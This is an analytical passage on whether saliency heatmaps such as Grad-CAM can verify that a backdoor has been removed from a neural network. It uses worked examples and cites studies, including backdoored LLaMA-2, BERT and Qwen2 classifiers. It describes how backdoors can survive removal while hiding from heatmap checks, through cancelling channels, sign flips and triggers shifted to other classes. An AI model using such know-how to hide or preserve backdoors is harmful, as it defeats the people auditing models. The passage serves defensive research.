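*A^k* is the grid of channel *k*, and *A^k_ij* is its activity at row *i*, column *j*. *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The weight *α_k^c* is the average gradient of the score for class *c* with respect to the channel's cells, so it is positive if more activity in that channel would raise the score. *L^c* is the heatmap for that class, which software then stretches to the image's size and usually rescales so that the hottest point is 1.

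Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They argue that cells with negative totals probably belong to other objects, and they found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes covered more than the object and located it less well. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) similarly reports that setting negative weights to zero generally improves localisation. But a map that locates the object better does not necessarily give a better account of how the network reached its answer.

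Averaging the gradients creates another discrepancy, because each channel gets one weight for the whole image even if the class score depends on it differently in different places. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels. When they showed people the two maps side by side, Grad-CAM's were usually larger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. For dogs, people judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the object 53% of the time and HiResCAM's 26% of the time. Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight the object makes it unhelpful for checking whether the network has gone back to using it.

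Hoang's network avoids this problem. It averages each channel over the whole grid before the final layers, so the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it loses nothing. However, two dense layers follow, in which every neuron connects to every input. Draelos and Carin's guarantee that the map reflects the class score holds only with a single such layer. With two, the weights are again local slopes, which can shrink when a score levels off. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) names this saturation as one reason gradient-based maps are incomplete.

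### What heatmaps do well

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it can reveal when a network gives right answers for the wrong reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out search results, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test. The heatmaps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%.

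Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such maps change people's minds about a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

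A planted marker, which is closer to a backdoor trigger, gives a similar result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to rely on a marker in its training images and classified 98% of marked test images correctly but only 63% of clean ones. Grad-CAM's hottest point was on the marker in every marked image. It was also at that spot in 92% of clean images, compared with 56% for input gradients. The textbook treats this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map reveals the network's dependence on the spot even when the marker is absent. It is less useful for checking a removal, because heat at that spot does not show whether marked and clean images affect the network differently.

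In all three cases, the useful evidence was heat where there should have been none. Someone who uses a heatmap to confirm a removal instead infers that the backdoor is gone because there is no heat at the trigger. A small example shows how that inference can fail.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the last layer has only two channels, each with four cells, and the input is a cat with a trigger in the bottom right corner. Channel *A* responds to the trigger and channel *B* to the animal:

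$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The target class is "airplane", and its score is 2 times the sum of *A*'s cells plus 0.5 times the sum of *B*'s. The Grad-CAM weights are then 2 and 0.5, and the map is

$$\text{ReLU}(2A + 0.5B) = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger cell holds 8 of the 10.5 units of heat, or 76%. In this simple network, the heat adds up to the airplane score, which would be 2.5 without the trigger. The map accurately shows the backdoor.

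Now suppose a removal method changes *A*'s weight from 2 to −2 and leaves everything else alone. The trigger cell becomes −8, and the ReLU sets it to zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(-2A + 0.5B) = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All the heat is now on the animal, so any score based on the share of heat at the trigger, including the trigger attention ratio, falls to zero. Yet the trigger, which used to raise the airplane score from 2.5 to 10.5, now lowers it from 2.5 to −5.5, a change of 8 units in either case. The attack has stopped working, but the network responds to the trigger as strongly as before. Gradient ascent, the removal method that Hoang monitored, pushes the trigger's effect from positive toward negative in this way.

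### Evidence against a class

A second heatmap is a simple but partial remedy for what the first one misses in this example. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe maps that reverse the sign of the gradients to show what counts against a class. After the weight change, the reversed map for "airplane" contains 8 units in the trigger cell and nothing elsewhere, so a checker who looked at both maps would see that the network still responds to the trigger.

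Cancellation is harder to detect. Suppose the removal leaves *A*'s weight at 2 but adds a third channel that also has activity 4 in the trigger cell, with a weight of −2. The contributions, 8 and −8, add up to zero. The trigger then has no visible effect on the ordinary map, the reversed map or the ASR, although its original connection to "airplane" is intact. Anything that weakened the new channel, such as pruning or further training, could bring the backdoor back. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) reports a related problem in ordinary classifiers, where negative activations cancelled positive ones in Grad-CAM's sum and useful signals disappeared.

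### Which class the map explains

A Grad-CAM map is computed for one class, and software often uses whichever class the network predicts. For a cat image containing the trigger, that class is "airplane" before a successful removal and "cat" afterwards, so the before and after maps explain different classes.

Suppose the two-by-two network also has a "cat" score equal to the sum of *B*'s cells, which is 5. The cat map has no heat at the trigger even while the backdoor works, because the cat score doesn't depend on *A*. If the removal only weakens *A*'s weight, from 2 to 0.5, the airplane score falls to 4.5, just below 5, and the network correctly answers "cat". A map of the predicted class now shows no heat at the trigger. A map for "airplane" would still have 44% of its heat in the trigger cell, and the trigger would still work on harder images. If *B* responded half as strongly, perhaps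 because the cat was partly hidden, "airplane" would win by 3.25 to 2.5. Without the trigger, "cat" would win by 2.5 to 1.25. A checker should therefore map the backdoor's target class both before and after the removal.

A heatmap also depends on whether the method explains a class's raw score or its probability. A class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, so a map of the probability mixes evidence about several classes. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while those in the integrated gradients family did better with raw scores. They also found that input gradients worked best with absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

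### Rescaling

Rescaling can make a network appear to rely more on the object than it did before. In the two-by-two example, the object's contribution stays the same when *A*'s weight changes sign, and the hottest object cell has a value of 1.5 both before and after. But if the software divides each map by its own maximum, that cell rises from 0.19 to 1 and changes from a faint colour to the brightest one.

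The opposite mistake is to conclude from a heatmap that a backdoor is intact when the trigger has lost nearly all its effect. If a removal divides both weights by 100, the trigger raises the airplane score by only 0.08, but its cell still holds 76% of the heat and the rescaled map looks the same as before. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was less than one in a quadrillion, yet Grad-CAM's map for that class still highlighted the cat. They present this as robustness to tampering, which is accurate if the goal is to locate the cat, but it also means that a bright region is no evidence that the network gives the class a high probability.

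*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for a whole set of maps, based on the 99th percentile of their values so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate. That would help when comparing several images from the same network. Comparing two networks takes more care, because removing a backdoor can change the size of all the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that dividing by the maximum makes maps suitable for people to view but does not preserve a quantity useful for comparing different models.

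### Coarse maps

The last convolutional layer has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps were 14 by 14. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a network whose last three convolutional layers have grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a small trigger shares its cell with a lot of background.

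Hoang's images are 32 by 32 pixels. If the network pads the edges of the image in its convolutions, the final grid is 8 by 8, and the 4-by-4 trigger fills exactly one of its 64 cells. (Without padding, the grid would be 3 by 3.) Heat can spread beyond that cell because each cell in the last layer draws on a window of up to 24 by 24 pixels. The trigger can therefore affect 16 cells, a quarter of the map. Stretching the map to the size of the image blurs the boundaries further, so heat just outside the trigger region may still come from the trigger.

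Earlier layers give finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps distinguish less well between classes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) therefore recommends stating which layer a Grad-CAM map comes from. It also recommends removing the highlighted regions to see whether the network's confidence changes.

### Triggers without a region

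Some triggers, such as Blend's overlay, WaNet's warp, or a colour tone or style, are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this limits LIME, giving the example of a network that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

The two-by-two network shows what a Grad-CAM map would look like in such a case. Let *A* respond to a blended trigger with activity 1 in every cell, and keep the original weights:

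$$\text{ReLU}(2A + 0.5B) = \begin{pmatrix}3.5&2.5\\2.5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger still contributes 8 of the 10.5 units, as the white square did, but the hottest cell is now the one with the animal. Whether or not the removal had worked, someone looking at this map would probably conclude that the network was using the animal. There is also no trigger region smaller than the whole image in which to add up the heat.

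### One image at a time

A heatmap describes how a network handled one image. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that an explanation can be accurate near one input without being accurate for the network as a whole. They give a broader view by choosing a small, varied set of images whose explanations cover the most important features. But no choice of images helps if none of the checker's images contains the trigger.

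The map itself may also be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes, as a minimum requirement, that a map should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. A method that fails this test cannot reliably show the effects of removing a backdoor, which also changes the weights. According to Draelos and Carin, guided backpropagation failed, producing convincing maps even from random weights, while input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it identifies the cause of an answer.

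*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives an example of a heatmap that misses the cause. A backdoored network labelled a picture of a harvester "tench", a kind of fish, because of the trigger, a yellow square in the corner. The square was obvious to the eye, but the heatmap highlighted the hay. Lin and colleagues could tell that the heatmap was wrong because they had planted the trigger. A checker unaware of the square might have concluded that the hay caused the error.

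## Watching heatmaps while a backdoor is being removed

Hoang claims that heatmaps let practitioners verify that a backdoor has been removed and recognise early when a removal is failing. Both claims are based on an experiment that tracked Grad-CAM heatmaps through every epoch (one full pass through the training data) of a backdoor removal.

### The experiment

The network is a small custom classifier for CIFAR-10, and its backdoor is the one described earlier: a white square of 4 by 4 pixels makes it answer "airplane". Hoang removes the backdoor by gradient ascent and adds two terms to the loss to protect ordinary recognition. In general form, such a three-part loss is

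$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;-\; \alpha\,L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images, and the second is the gradient ascent on triggered ones. The third is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which helps a network retain an old skill while learning a new one. EWC penalises each weight *θ_i* for moving away from its starting value *θ_i⁰*, in proportion to *F_i*, an estimate of how much the network's normal outputs depend on that weight. The constants *α* and *λ* set the balance between the terms. A recovery phase of further training then restores clean accuracy.

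EWC has a drawback here because it keeps weights that serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition close to their starting, backdoored values. The ascent therefore has to work mainly through other weights. It may lower the airplane score by creating an effect that opposes the trigger's, instead of undoing the original connection. If the two effects cancel, the heatmap shows nothing at the trigger, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

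At each epoch, Hoang computes heatmaps for five triggered images. The trigger attention ratio (TAR) summarises a heatmap *H* in one number:

$$\text{TAR} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{trigger}} H_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{object}} H_{ij}}$$

A TAR above 1 means that the trigger region contains more heat than the object region. The results were:

| Measure | Before removal | After removal | Relative fall |
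|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 96.51% | 5.52% | 94% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.49% | 82.06% | 0.5% |
| TAR | 1.876 | 0.604 | 68% |

The removal stopped most of the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, although 5.52% may still be above the rate for a clean network. Hoang interprets the fall in TAR as a shift of attention from the trigger to the object, and concludes that the removal can be verified.

### What a trigger attention ratio of 0.604 means

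Hoang does not define the object region, so the score can't be interpreted without an assumption. The simplest is that the object region is everything outside the trigger. The trigger's share of all the heat is then

$$\frac{\text{TAR}}{1+\text{TAR}}$$

which was 65% before the removal and 38% after it. The square covers 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 1.6%. If the heat were spread evenly, TAR would be 16/1,008, or about 0.016. So on this assumption, the trigger still has more than a third of the heat after the removal, and TAR is nearly 40 times as high as for an even map.

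If the object region is narrower, the 38% becomes an upper limit, because some heat may lie outside both regions. The trigger still has more heat per pixel than the object, about ten times as much if the object region is a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The two would be equal only if the object region contained about 26 pixels, roughly a 5-by-5 patch, which is too small for most objects in these photographs. A ratio of the average heat per pixel in the two regions would be easier to read, since an even map would score 1 whatever the sizes of the regions.

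Stretching the heatmap to the size of the image also lowers TAR. If padding gives the last layer the 8-by-8 grid described earlier, the trigger fills one cell. Software commonly stretches such a grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. Even if the trigger's cell had all the heat, about 23% of it would then land outside the square, and TAR would be 3.3. The square could therefore hold at most 77% of the heat, and 38% is about half of that.

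Five images is also a very small sample. With an ASR of 5.52%, there is a 75% chance that the attack fails on all five randomly chosen images from other classes, so the heatmaps would probably include no cases where the backdoor still works. An average over five images can be misleading too. If one image had a TAR of 3 and the other four had a TAR of 0.005, the average would be 0.604, although the trigger would dominate one heatmap and be almost absent from the others.

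These results don't prove that the backdoor survived. A white square in the corner of a photograph has sharp edges and strong contrast, so a never-poisoned network's heatmap might also highlight it. If such a network scored about 0.6 on the same images, Hoang's result would be expected after a complete removal. If it scored 0.05, the removal would have left a strong response to the trigger. Hoang gives no score for a never-poisoned network, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two. Getting that score would require only one more training run of a small network and the same five images.

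### Heatmap coverage and attention shift

An earlier study of heatmaps and unlearning, *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues, 2024), concerns privacy instead of backdoors. Using more than a million thermal images of a harbour front, the researchers trained a network to count the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in each image, then tried to make it stop counting people. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch on counts that left people out.

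The experiment tested four ways of changing the original network. One was fine-tuning on the new counts. The other three also ended with fine-tuning, but first pruned the 95% of weights with the smallest values, reset those same weights to random values, or added random noise to the convolutional weights. The heatmaps came from SIDU, a gradient-free method that uses the channels of the last convolutional layer as masks and measures how much each mask changes the output and how distinctive the resulting output is.

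Pujol Vidal and colleagues proposed two scores. Heatmap coverage (HC) is the share of a heatmap's total heat that falls inside a marked region, averaged over *N* images:

$$\text{HC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{sum}(H_j\odot M_j)}{\text{sum}(H_j)}$$

Here *M_j* is 1 inside the boxes around the chosen objects in image *j* and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Applied to a trigger, HC would avoid the problem of the undefined object region, because it divides by all the heat. Attention shift (AS) measures how much the heatmaps changed between the original network and the new one:

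$$\text{AS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{std}\big(H_j^{\text{new}}-H_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

where std is the standard deviation over all the pixels. The table shows their results for HC. The last column divides the heat on people by the heat on other objects, which gives a rough equivalent of TAR.

| Network | Average counting error | Heat on people | Heat on other objects | People / other objects |
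|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.398% | 0.390% | 1.02 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.122% | 0.330% | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.280% | 0.683% | 0.41 |
| Pruned | 0.61 | 0.251% | 0.643% | 0.39 |
| Reset | 0.57 | 0.221% | 0.546% | 0.41 |
| Noise added | 0.59 | 0.199% | 0.763% | 0.26 |

The four changed networks make nearly the same counting errors, but their heatmaps put 1.6 to 2.3 times as much heat on people as the retrained network's do. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that traces of the unwanted pattern remain. This is some of the better evidence for using heatmaps this way, because the heat score separates networks that the counting error barely distinguishes. However, they did not independently measure what each network had retained about people, for example by testing how quickly it could learn to count them again, so the extra heat might reflect retained knowledge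 or some other difference between the networks.

The retrained network also shows why a check for backdoor removal shouldn't require heatmaps to have no heat on people. Its heatmaps still had considerable heat around people, although it had never been trained to count them. One likely reason is that bicycles often have riders, so that part of the image can help a network count bicycles. The network would have failed such a check even though it had nothing to unlearn.

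The last column shows a weakness of ratios such as TAR. The network with added noise looks cleaner than the retrained one (0.26 against 0.37), even though it has 63% more heat on people. Its ratio is lower because it also has more than twice as much heat on the other objects. TAR can likewise fall because heat on the object rises, even if the trigger keeps most of its heat. Reporting the trigger's share of all the heat alongside TAR would make this visible.

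Attention shift is harder to justify. The retrained network had the largest shift, 2.09 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.39 to 1.49 × 10⁻⁵ for the four changed networks. Pujol Vidal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that some attention to people remains. But the score doesn't depend on where the heat moved, so a shift towards people would count as much as a shift away from them. The retrained network also started from different random weights, which would change its heatmaps somewhat even if the training task were exactly the same. The natural baseline would be the attention shift between two networks trained for the same task from different random weights.

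Pujol Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the heatmaps show the regions that really matter, and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods. *Forget and Explain* (2025) extends heatmap-based verification to networks that work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. It computes attribution scores before and after deleting chosen nodes. The deletion methods it covers include complete retraining, so its procedure includes the comparison that Hoang's experiment lacks.

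### Before-and-after pictures

Many papers show heatmaps from before and after a removal and present the difference as evidence. *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a face-recognition network made to forget one person. Before the unlearning, the heatmaps highlighted that person's face. Afterwards, the highlighting on the face weakened or disappeared and moved to the background, while the heatmaps for other people stayed the same.

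The heatmaps fit the claim that the network forgot the person, but they are a weak test because of how the unlearning method works. The method reduces how sensitive the score for the person's class is to changes in that person's photographs, compared with the scores for other classes. Input-gradient heatmaps display this kind of sensitivity, and Grad-CAM's weights are gradients too. The training objective is therefore close to reducing heat on the face, which could happen even if other information about the person remains in the network. Cheng and colleagues give stronger evidence elsewhere in the paper by comparing the unlearned network's accuracy and outputs with those of a network retrained without the forgotten data.

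*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows even more clearly how little heatmaps can establish about a network. Its method, TRIM, removes triggers from incoming images and does not change the network. In the paper's Grad-CAM heatmaps, the heat on triggered images is on the trigger or scattered. After TRIM cleans the images, the heat returns to the object shown, a traffic sign or a fish. The paper says the heatmaps confirm that TRIM reliably suppresses the trigger's effects. That may be a fair claim about those images, but the backdoor is still in the network, and the next triggered image that TRIM fails to clean can activate it. The same before-and-after heatmaps could appear in a paper on removing backdoors from networks, where readers would take them as evidence that the backdoor was gone.

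A few well-chosen pictures can also hide a high failure rate. TRIM makes one pass per image and removes the first trigger it detects, so an image with several triggers may keep some of them. Whether this matters depends on how often the remaining triggers still work, which has to be measured over many images.

### Spotting a failing removal early

Hoang also claims that if the heat has not moved away from the trigger by epochs 5 to 7, the practitioner should conclude that the removal is failing, stop it and change the settings. A reliable rule of this kind would save computing time, especially with large networks.

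The evidence for the rule is one successful removal. Hoang reports no failed run, so the experiment does not show what TAR does when a removal fails. It might stay high, as the rule assumes, but it might also fall in the first few epochs and then level off, or fall completely while the backdoor survives in another form. One success also does not show how often the rule would stop a removal that was merely slow.

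A practitioner can also measure ASR after every epoch, which takes less compute per image than a heatmap because it needs no backward pass. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that are not airplanes, and measuring ASR on even a random 500 of them would give a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points.

TAR could still give an earlier warning because it changes gradually, while ASR depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose the removal lowers the probability of "airplane" on every triggered image from 99% to 60%. The ASR remains 100%, although the backdoor is much weaker, and a heatmap might reveal the change. The average probability of "airplane" over the triggered images would also reveal it, and it comes from the same forward pass as the ASR. TAR is worth using as an early warning only if it predicts the outcome better than both the ASR and this average.

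An experiment could settle this by repeating the removal a few hundred times with different triggers, networks, step sizes and random starting points, including enough weak settings that many runs fail. The researchers would record TAR, ASR and the average target-class probability at every epoch. They would count a run as failed if its final ASR, measured after the recovery phase, was clearly above that of a never-poisoned network. Measuring it earlier could miss failures, because Iwahana and colleagues found that further training on clean images can bring a backdoor back.

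The main question would be whether TAR at epoch 5 predicts the final ASR better than ASR at epoch 5 does. TAR and ASR will usually fall together, so the most informative comparison is between runs with the same early ASR. If the runs with higher TAR fail more often, the heatmap adds information beyond the early ASR. The researchers should choose the stopping threshold on some runs and test it on others, preferably with different triggers and networks. They would also need roughly 35 failed runs to estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within ten percentage points.

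Cheng and colleagues come closer to this standard with a stopping rule that uses no heatmaps. During unlearning, they track how sensitive the scores for unrelated classes are to the data that the network should forget. This sensitivity falls and then recovers, and they stop when it has risen back to a set multiple of its starting value. On one task, at several learning rates, accuracy on the remaining data approached that of a retrained network at about the time the sensitivity returned to its starting value. The rule looks less general across tasks, because the thresholds they used ranged from 0.93 to 3 times the starting value in single unlearning tasks and reached 10 times in a series of them. Someone without a retrained network for comparison would not know which threshold to choose.

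Some form of monitoring is useful during gradient ascent. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. Ascent on real triggered examples removed backdoors well, even those planted by an attack designed to resist removal. But it was unstable, and continuing for too long made the results worse. With reconstructed triggers, it often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy. A practitioner therefore needs to know when to stop, but can detect this kind of overshoot directly from clean accuracy and ASR.

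### When the trigger moves to another class

Trigger shifting is a better argument for monitoring more than ASR. In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this term for their finding that gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to another class instead of neutralising it. ASR counts only the attacker's original target class, so it falls to almost nothing while the trigger still controls the network's answer.

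The mathematics of the loss explains why. Let *z_k* be the network's score for class *k*, *p_k* the corresponding probability and *t* the target class. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write the slopes of the loss as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq t)$$

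Gradient ascent lowers the target's score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability. The second most probable class's score therefore rises fastest, whether or not that class is correct.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a triggered picture of a cat probabilities of 96% for airplane, 3% for ship and 1% for cat. If ascent acts directly on the scores in small steps, then by the time "airplane" has fallen to 8%, "ship" has risen to 89% and "cat" to only 3%. The trigger no longer produces "airplane", but it still causes the picture to be misclassified. The shift may be less complete in a real network, where many images share the same weights and training on clean images also affects the result. With only two classes, making one less likely always makes the other more likely, so a triggered input that really belongs to the target class is pushed towards the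 wrong answer.

Hoang's figures, an ASR of 5.52% and a clean accuracy of 82.06%, do not rule out a shift in which the network labels most triggered images "ship". Heatmaps could reveal this shift, but only if they are computed for the right class. A map for "airplane" might show little heat at the trigger, because the trigger now counts against that class and Grad-CAM drops negative evidence. A map for "ship", or for whichever class the network predicts, should show the trigger clearly. Practitioners who use heatmaps during gradient ascent should therefore compute them for both the original target and the predicted class.

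A simpler check is to add the trigger to test inputs from every class, keep their correct labels and measure accuracy. If the trigger has been redirected, accuracy will be lower than for a network that never had the backdoor. Zhao et al. and Chapagain et al. both use this comparison on text classifiers, where the trigger may be a rare word, an added phrase or an unusual sentence structure.

The table shows three of the 45 combinations of network, dataset and attack that Chapagain and colleagues tested, all for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Robust gradient ascent, Zhao and colleagues' remedy, weakens the ascent as it proceeds. Negative preference optimisation trains the network to avoid the attacker's answers. TICU, by Chapagain and colleagues, trains the network to give the same output with and without the trigger.

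| Network and trigger | Removal method | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Triggered accuracy of a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, sentence structure | Negative preference optimisation | 5.96% | 66.89% | 78.99% |
| | TICU | 19.96% | 79.35% | |
| BERT, added phrase | Robust gradient ascent | 3.61% | 84.85% | 89.40% |
| | TICU | 11.51% | 90.44% | |
| Qwen2, added phrase | Robust gradient ascent | 3.25% | 91.39% | 94.01% |
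| | TICU | 6.36% | 93.74% | |

In each pair, the method with the lower ASR is further from the clean network in triggered accuracy. In the most striking case, LLaMA-2, an ASR of 5.96% and a triggered accuracy of 66.89% imply that the network recognised only about 40% of positive reviews containing the trigger, assuming that "positive" was the target class and half of the test reviews were positive. On those assumptions, the trigger had begun to push reviews towards "negative". The LLaMA-2 result had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs. TICU was best in 30 of the 45 combinations, by Chapagain and colleagues' count.

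TICU's training goal suggests another check that needs no heatmap. Run the network on the same input with and without the trigger and compare the two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*. If their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most *ε*, then the probability of any class can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

For *ε* = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. This comparison registers a change towards any class, unlike ASR, and measures the trigger's whole effect on the answer, unlike a heatmap. It would also have caught the two-by-two network in which the trigger's effect changed sign, as long as the probabilities changed noticeably.

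The bound covers only the inputs and triggers that the checker tries, as Chapagain and colleagues point out. Heatmaps of the white square have the same limit. In further tests, Abad, Franch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to ignore alternative triggers that a search had found, but attack success rates were still above 95% for three of the four attacks.

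## How well heatmaps find a trigger that is known to be there

A blank spot on a heatmap is evidence that a trigger has stopped working only if the same method would have highlighted the trigger while it still worked. Suppose half of all removals fail, and a method highlights 98% of working triggers and 10% of triggers that no longer work. If the heatmap is blank at the trigger, the probability that the backdoor still works falls from 50% to about 2%. If the method instead highlights only 20% of working triggers, the probability falls only to about 47%.

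Researchers can measure how well heatmaps find a trigger by planting a backdoor in a network. They know that stamping the trigger on an image changes the network's answer to the target class, so a good heatmap for that class should highlight the trigger. Ordinary photographs provide nothing to compare a heatmap with, because nobody knows for certain which pixels led to the network's answer.

### Overlap and recovery

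Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the networks had one target class and a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes, each with a trigger of a different texture, colour or shape. The triggers appeared in the bottom right corner or at random positions. The researchers tested seven attribution methods on 100 images, using only triggered images that the network misclassified.

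They turned each heatmap into a rectangle by running an edge detector over it and drawing the smallest box around all the edges. Intersection over union (IOU) then compares this box *B′* with the box *B* around the true trigger:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap B')}{\text{area}(B \cup B')}$$

Intersection over union is 1 if the boxes match perfectly and 0 if they do not overlap. The recovering rate measures whether the detected box contains what caused the error. The researchers replaced the pixels inside that box with those from the original, trigger-free image and counted how often the network then gave the correct answer.

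The table shows results for two of the networks, both with the trigger in the corner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

| Method | ResNet-50, 20×20 trigger: IOU | Recovering rate | VGG-16, 40×40 trigger: IOU | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
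| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the lowest IOU of the seven methods, 0.16, and the highest recovering rate. Its box covered the whole trigger and a lot of background. If the box always contained the trigger, that IOU corresponds to a box of about 50 by 50 pixels around a 20-by-20 trigger. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's IOU was almost the same, but its recovering rate was only 0.13. It highlighted a small area inside the trigger, and replacing that area left enough of the trigger to fool the network.

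A low IOU can mean that the heatmap highlights too much of the image or that it misses most of the trigger, and only the second is dangerous for someone checking whether a backdoor has been removed. The recovering rate doesn't penalize highlighting too much, so a box around the whole image would always score as well as the original image. Lin and colleagues added another score, the recovering difference, which is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the replacement.

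They conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate in 14 of the 18 networks with several target classes and in 8 of the 18 with one. But its average intersection over union (IOU) for the single-target networks was between 0.31 and 0.57, so its boxes were usually far from exact.

The trigger's position also mattered. For a 60-by-60 trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's IOU was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was at random positions. Occlusion moves its grey square in fixed steps, and feature ablation blanks out fixed groups of pixels, so both depend on how well the trigger lines up with their grid.

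### Correcting the scores

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found three problems with this scoring. Lin and colleagues took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not for others. They used a fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as highlighted, although the same threshold can select a much larger share of one heatmap than of another. They also scored a box around the highlighted pixels instead of the pixels themselves. Ya and colleagues took absolute values for every gradient method, selected the hottest pixels up to the number in the trigger, and calculated the IOU from those pixels. Changing the threshold had the largest effect.

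The comparison of the old and corrected scores used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The triggers were small white patterns in the corner or elsewhere in the image. The table gives the range of IOU over four triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Old scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.065–0.306 | 0.212–0.346 |
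| Guided backpropagation | 0.131–0.434 | 0.212–0.346 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011–0.058 | 0.000–0.005 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.174–0.329 | 0.207–0.348 |
| Occlusion | 0.314–0.437 | 0.537–0.928 |
| Feature ablation | 0.137–0.543 | 0.385–0.579 |
| LIME | 0.002–0.184 | 0.964–0.991 |

LIME tied with Grad-CAM for last place under the old scoring but was nearly perfect under the corrected scoring. The networks and methods were the same, so a practitioner using the old ranking would have rejected the best method because of a scoring rule.

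The corrected score assumes that the checker knows the size of the trigger. When Ya and colleagues instead used Otsu's method, a standard algorithm, to choose a separate threshold for each heatmap, the ranking hardly changed.

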